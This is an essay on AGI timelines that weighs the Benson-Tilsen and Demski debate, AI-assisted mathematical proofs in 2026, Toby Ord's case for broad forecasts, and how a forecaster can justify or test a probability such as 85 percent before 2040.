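| Benson-Tilsen's step | Demski's reply |
|---|---|
| General intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas | Agrees, but expects them to be easier to find |
| Computers don't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge | Agrees, but a bridge is much more likely when people are trying to build one |
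| AGI is therefore probably a long way off, before we look at the evidence | Doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would put every bridge a long way off |
| No strong evidence shows that researchers already have most of the ideas | Being able to talk to a computer much as one talks to a person looks like strong evidence |

Benson-Tilsen answers the last reply with what he calls the missing update. He argues that when AI learned to hold a conversation, people rightly concluded that it was more general than they had expected, but they should also have concluded that conversation takes less general intelligence than they had thought. Demski partly agrees, because in 2016 he had expected a machine this fluent to understand much more.

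Benson-Tilsen concludes from these steps that our forecasts should be fairly uninformed, and that an uninformed forecast spreads its probability over a long period. The second claim is weaker than it looks, because a forecaster can spread her probability in more than one way, and being uninformed gives her no reason to prefer one. Suppose she knows only that AGI will take between 1 and 1,000 years. If she spreads her probability evenly over the years, the chance of arrival within 13 years is about 1 percent. If she spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 1 to 10 years is as likely as 100 to 1,000, the chance is 37 percent.

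### Demski's case for continued progress

In his first argument, Demski compared language models with students. GPT-1 wrote roughly like a child in elementary school, GPT-4 like an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that these models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so a halt near the human level would not be a coincidence. Demski accepted that this invalidated the argument as he had written it.

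Demski also cited two changes in training methods over about four years as evidence that AI companies can find a new method when the old one stops producing gains. A model that only imitates human text can't be expected to get much better than the text. In 2022 OpenAI added training on people's judgements of the model's answers, which raised the limit to roughly what people can recognise as good. In 2024 it began rewarding models for reasoning that led to answers a computer could check, and a computer can check some answers that no person could have produced.

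Knowing how often such changes happen is useful only to someone who also knows how many more are needed. If they keep coming at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least three more before 2040 is 96 percent, of at least five 78 percent, and of at least ten only 12 percent. Benson-Tilsen would also deny that they are the right kind of change. He compares them to adding horses to a carriage. Even if the number of horses doubled several times, that would be no reason to expect a carriage to pull a skyscraper soon. Vehicles became far more powerful only because people invented engines.

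Another participant, Mateusz, objected that Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness somebody named, but should expect further weaknesses that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that AI researchers don't need to foresee every problem, because they can try again whenever a method fails. This is a good reason to expect success eventually, but a weaker reason to expect it within thirteen years, since there is time for only a limited number of attempts if each one takes a large training run.

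Demski's other main argument was that AI doesn't need to be very creative to bring AGI closer. Automating research might be enough. He thinks the field has always had more ideas than people to try them, and that a professor's vision can take generations of graduate students thirty years to implement. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could test every neglected idea and combine the ones that worked.

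Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would speed up the relevant research more than twofold. Most researchers never have a single idea of the kind he has in mind, and more spare time doesn't produce proportionally more of them. He also thought the AI companies weren't looking for such ideas. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed doesn't settle this, because he had explicitly set aside how fast companies could do what they were already doing. The finding would be evidence against him only if that work leads to AGI, which is what the two of them disagreed about.

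By the end Demski had lowered his forecast to about 30 percent. He thought his original forecast would come true only if one or two more changes in training method were enough, or if larger training runs were enough before the money ran out around 2028. Benson-Tilsen kept his forecast at 1 percent or less by 2030. In an earlier essay he had given AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance within 10 to 15 years and a median arrival date around 2075, so he would also reject an 85 percent chance of AGI before 2040.

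### Novel work in 2026

Both men agreed in 2025 that language models did badly at novel work. That November, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) went further, arguing that in trillions of words of output, these models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic or technical field. Mathematics has since provided a good test, because a proof of an open problem can't be copied.

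In June 2026 a group called First Proof gave AI systems ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. According to *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers, and four AI systems between them earned a passing grade on seven. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63 percent of these results were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

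On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Many mathematicians had expected a proof to take much longer. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. By early December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

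These results refute Bouchard's claim as a description of what AI can do now. The low share of counterexamples among them also suggests that AI does more than search through possibilities faster than people can, as a sceptic might still object. If AI only searched faster, we would expect mostly counterexamples, since a fast search is suited to finding a single case that breaks a rule. Counterexamples made up only 21 percent of OpenAI's results. In djbinder's count of the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

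Another possibility is that AI recombines techniques that people invented. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he recognised one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions to almost unrelated problems, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. A definition of novel work that excludes using a known trick in an unexpected place would also exclude most human mathematics.

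Tao had said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. It is hard to tell which of these Alpöge and Claude found, because the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as slop. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

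In the debate Benson-Tilsen had named three things he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years. One was to come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their colleagues'. This is different from proving things, and he has said elsewhere that he would regard it as a fairly strong sign of general intelligence. The mathematician Daniel Litt makes a similar distinction in a post that Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes, asking whether AI can find a new technique, make an interesting new definition or ask the right question. Litt doubts that any part of mathematical research is permanently out of AI's reach, and he admitted in February that he had been poorly calibrated even about existing models.

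It is too early to say whether this prediction has failed, because mathematicians have had only two months with most of OpenAI's results and two weeks with the Riemann proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could use them to do many new things. If mathematicians start building theories on concepts that AI introduced, Benson-Tilsen will have been wrong about one of his own tests.

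### What remains of the objection

A forecaster can work out how much AI's mathematical results in 2026 should change her beliefs by comparing three views. Suppose she began the year giving 30 percent to the view that AI is becoming creative in general, 30 percent to the view that it is becoming creative only where someone can check the answer, and 40 percent to the view that it merely repeats what people have written. Suppose she also thinks the results had a 40 percent chance of occurring if either of the first two views is true, and a 2 percent chance if the third is true.

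| View | Before | Chance of the year's results | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative in general | 30% | 40% | 48% |
| Creative only where answers are checkable | 30% | 40% | 48% |
| Only repeats | 40% | 2% | 3% |

The third view now has almost no probability, but the first two are still equally likely, and a hundred more proved theorems would not change that. Williams raises the same possibility, that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

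An AI that usually fails can still be useful if its answers are easy to check. OpenAI's model got results on about 9 percent of the problems it tried, an extraordinary rate for open problems. Mathematicians can discard a failed proof with little effort, especially when a computer checks it. If AI had the same success rate with business strategies, somebody would have to examine about eleven of them to find a good one, and might need years to find out which it was. AI companies also use checkable answers for training, so checking helps both when the model learns and when people use it.

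Software shows a similar gap. Redwood Research forecast in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of fairly difficult software tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. On METR's more varied collection of tasks, AI's time horizon is only about a working week, and METR's staff did not find the tests that models designed useful. This somewhat supports the second view, though it is evidence about AI in 2026 and may not hold in 2039.

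The other main part of the objection is learning efficiency, and success in mathematics is barely relevant to it. Bouchard gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that practised the video game StarCraft II for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Even a professional who had played for two thirds of every day from birth to age 35 would have practised for only 23 years, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice. Bouchard argues that a system like this can't learn work that has few records, such as psychotherapy or private negotiations, and can't keep up when the work changes.

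AlphaStar is an old system, and its gap may not apply to current ones. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is far worse than current models. He predicted that AI wouldn't soon match the leading models of 2025 with 300 times less data, and later thought the figure should be 1,000 or 3,000. Demski argued that very little money had gone into the BabyLM Challenge, so its results didn't show what a large company could do.

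Slow learning would matter less if copies of an AI could share what they learn. A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined an assistant that learns a hundred times more slowly than a person. It would need to see a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 to 10, which no office would tolerate. But if a thousand offices do the same task, a developer could collect one example from each and give every copy of the AI what was learned from them all. Slow learning would be the biggest problem for work that differs between workplaces. AI that couldn't do such work would fail most definitions of AGI, though it might still transform society.

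### Ord's broad distribution

In March 2026 Toby Ord proposed that most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and adopt broad ones, which give serious weight to dates from the next few years to late in the century. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126.

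Ord gives two reasons for adopting a wide range of dates. First, well-informed people from several fields still disagree after years of argument, and anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that the others are almost certainly wrong. Second, many of these people have wide distributions too. Kokotajlo, known for his short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts, but still put the chance of it arriving after 2050 at more than 10 percent. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to average three published forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil, which had very different medians.

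He doesn't think uncertainty allows people to pick whichever date they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't justify planning as if it won't erupt by pointing out that experts also find that outcome credible.

A broad distribution can still put 85 percent of its probability before 2040. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50 percent by 2032, 85 percent by the end of 2039 and 90 percent by 2060. Her 80 percent interval runs from the end of 2027 to 2060, which is more than thirty years. Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord uses as an example of a broad one, puts 76 percent before January 2037, which implies roughly 80 percent before 2040.

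Ord's own distribution gives transformative AI about a 53 percent chance of arriving before 2040, if the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve through his median and his 90 percent date. Raising that to 85 percent would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5. Some of the evidence since March, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, might provide part of that, but in July Ord still doubted that automated coding would lead to runaway progress.

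An 85 percent forecast is harder to reconcile with the advice to respect disagreement than with the advice to be broad. Suppose a forecaster's own evidence points to 95 percent, and she treats Ord's 53 percent as the view of an equally well-informed person. If she weights the two equally, she gets 74 percent by averaging probabilities and 82 percent by averaging log-odds. To reach 85 percent, she has to give her own view a weight of 76 percent with the first method or 57 percent with the second. She can have good reasons for this, such as evidence the others haven't seen or a better record on similar questions. Finding her own argument more convincing isn't a good reason, because the others also find their own arguments more convincing.

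Disagreement also has limits as evidence. It sometimes persists because the facts leave the matter open, and sometimes because a few people have stopped looking at the facts. Ord's rule works best for people who can't tell these cases apart, which is most people. A specialist who can explain exactly where the other side went wrong has less reason to follow the rule, though specialists tend to overestimate how often they can do this.

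### Whether the numbers are too arbitrary to use

Some critics would reject both 85 and 53 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They rejected three possible grounds for such an estimate. Forecasters can't count similar past events, because there have been none. They can't calculate the chance from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, because no such theory exists for AI. They can rely on judgement, but nobody can check whether their judgement is any good on a question like this.

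The argument applies less strongly to arrival dates than to extinction, because forecasters can measure several things that should change before AGI arrives and can check their predictions about them within months. But the base rate for AGI is weak, no accepted theory gives the threshold, and a good record of forecasting time horizons may not carry over to forecasting AGI. An 85 percent forecast therefore rests largely on judgement, as these critics would expect.

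Demski's account of his own views supports them. His median date for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Benson-Tilsen, but only a few years away after he talks with Kokotajlo. Bouchard's figures also shifted, but for a different reason. In November 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and later that month put the chance by the end of 2034 at well under 1 in 5,000. Bouchard explained that both numbers expressed the same feeling about how unlikely AGI was, and that the first had expressed it poorly. On this view, a probability is a way to tell other people how unlikely something seems, and any precision in it is an illusion.

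Many philosophers who share these worries prefer to represent a person's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and they update every member of the set on each new piece of evidence. For AGI before 2040, reasonable starting estimates run from about 1.2 to 15 percent. If a forecaster thinks her evidence has a likelihood ratio somewhere between 30 and 300, her range becomes 27 to 98 percent. The range describes the evidence more accurately than "85 percent" does, and it shows how much the 85 depends on choices she could have made differently.

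But if a range begins with every probability between 0 and 100 percent, no finite amount of evidence can narrow it, because some starting estimate will always be extreme enough to outweigh the evidence. The forecaster therefore has to exclude some starting estimates, and her cutoffs are as arbitrary as a single number would be.

It is also unclear how to act on a range. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrates this with a pair of bets, adapted here to AGI. The first pays $15 if AGI doesn't arrive before 2040 and costs $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if AGI arrives before 2040 and costs $10 if it doesn't. Somebody who takes both is certain to gain $5. With a range of 27 to 98 percent, each bet has an expected loss at one end of the range, so a cautious person could turn down the first and then the second, and miss the certain $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one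 of them. Defenders of ranges answer that the cautious person should consider the bets together, but people often don't know about the second bet when they decide on the first.

The Bayesian reply to all these critics is that people act on a probability even when they refuse to state one. Ord uses the example of a book that needs five years to have any effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving first, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. On a constant hazard of 13.6 percent a year, the chance of AGI within five years is 52 percent, and the book keeps less than half its value. An author who starts the book has taken a position on how likely AI is to arrive first, even if she hasn't written down a probability.

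This reply justifies giving a number, but not a precise one. A forecaster could sensibly compromise by acting on 85 percent and saying how easily it would change. She might add that other reasonable inputs give anything from 60 to 95 percent, and that she can't really distinguish 85 from 80. Readers then know that a single new argument could change her estimate a lot, which they wouldn't expect if she were giving 85 percent to drawing a red ball from an urn with 85 red balls in 100.

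### Low figures need reasons too

A probability near zero is as confident as one near 100 percent, though people who distrust high forecasts sometimes treat a low one as the safe choice. Under Davidson's central starting estimate, which takes no account of what AI can do, AGI had about a 1.9 percent chance of arriving in the seven years from 2026 to 2032. Bouchard's figure of less than 0.1 percent is at least 19 times lower. Moving from the first figure to the second requires evidence against AGI arriving in that period with a likelihood ratio of at least 19, and it requires giving no weight to the progress of the last decade.

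Bouchard does give reasons, including the cost of larger training runs, AI's difficulty in learning from video and the lack of data for many jobs. But several of these are claims that researchers need a discovery and that nobody knows when it will come. Someone who has no idea when a discovery will come can't be 99.9 percent sure that it won't come within seven years. Even if AGI needs four unrelated breakthroughs, each arriving at random once a decade on average, the chance that all four come within four years, leaving three years to turn them into AGI, is 1.2 percent. This is more than ten times Bouchard's figure.

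One of the reasons has also turned out to be false. Language models had not produced a single novel idea, which was supposed to show that they can't generalise and that a million times more data and computing might not help. Less than a year later, mathematicians were reading hundreds of AI proofs. Anyone who lowered their forecast in 2025 for this reason should then have raised it by the same amount.

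Low forecasts have done badly in mathematics more generally. Williams reports that after AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which had been given a 5 percent chance, superforecasters gave only a 10 percent chance to another being solved by the end of the year. Alpöge and Claude then proved the Riemann hypothesis. The second forecast already took the first surprise into account, so we can multiply the two probabilities. If both were right, this pair of events had a 1 in 200 chance. We notice surprises more than non-events, so the overall record of low forecasts is better than this example suggests, but it doesn't support the idea that low forecasts are cautious.

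Arguments about the burden of proof don't settle the matter either. In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader said that sceptics have to explain why AI should stop improving now, after years of steady progress. Another wanted believers to compare their forecast carefully with past failed predictions about new technologies and show why the same blind spots don't apply. Both requests are reasonable, and a forecaster who gives 85 percent or 1 percent should be able to answer them.

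### Testing a high credence

An 85 percent forecast should explain what causes the trend and why those causes will last until AI reaches AGI. "AI has been improving exponentially" describes the past without explaining it. A better answer is that more computing power and better algorithms have driven progress, that growth in computing power will probably slow around 2030, and that by then AI will do enough research to make up for the slowdown. A critic can dispute each of these claims separately. None of these causes obviously produces skill at work that nobody can check, so the forecaster also has to give a reason to expect that skill.

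A forecaster who relies on a trend should also say what would make her give it up, precisely enough to leave little room for argument later. A commenter on the 2025 debate made a good attempt at this. He thought AI's real weakness was acting independently, and said he would raise his probability of short timelines to 75 percent or more if AI showed competence at this. He later specified a time horizon of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks. METR has since measured a time horizon of about 40 hours. But METR's tasks come with clear instructions, so he could fairly question whether they are realistic, and there is still some room to argue about whether his condition has been met.

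A prediction is most useful when its probability differs between rival views. Consider a forecaster whose credence is split evenly between AI that is creative in general and AI that is creative only where answers can be checked. Another AI proof of a famous theorem would not help her choose, because proofs can be checked and so it fits both views. She could instead predict whether, by the end of 2028, METR's staff will find most AI-designed tests worth using. She gives this a 60 percent chance on the first view and 15 percent on the second. Her credence in the first view would then rise from 50 to 80 percent if it happens and fall to 32 percent if it doesn't. This prediction puts her at risk of being wrong, and it lets people who disagree with her see in advance what would count against them.

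She can use the same split to check whether 85 percent leaves enough room for the view she thinks is wrong. If she gives a 48 percent chance to the view that creativity appears only where answers can be checked, and an even chance of AGI before 2040 if that view is right, then there is at least a 24 percent chance that AGI won't arrive by then, and her forecast can't exceed 76 percent. Sceptics can make the same check. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), was surer than ever that language models wouldn't grow into AGI, but still kept about 20 percent for the possibility that they would lead to transformative technology or to catastrophe.

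Finally, she can ask whether she would accept her own argument if it supported the opposite conclusion. If she dismisses seventy years without AGI as too crude a pattern to extend, she can't extend a seven-year trend in time horizons without explaining why it is better evidence. If she asks Benson-Tilsen to name the missing ideas, she should be able to say how she knows that none are missing. She can also write the best case for 30 percent and ask someone who holds that view whether they accept it. If she can't write a version they accept, she doesn't know whether she has answered their case. Benson-Tilsen complained that even after months of debate, he couldn't state the case for short timelines in a way its supporters would accept.
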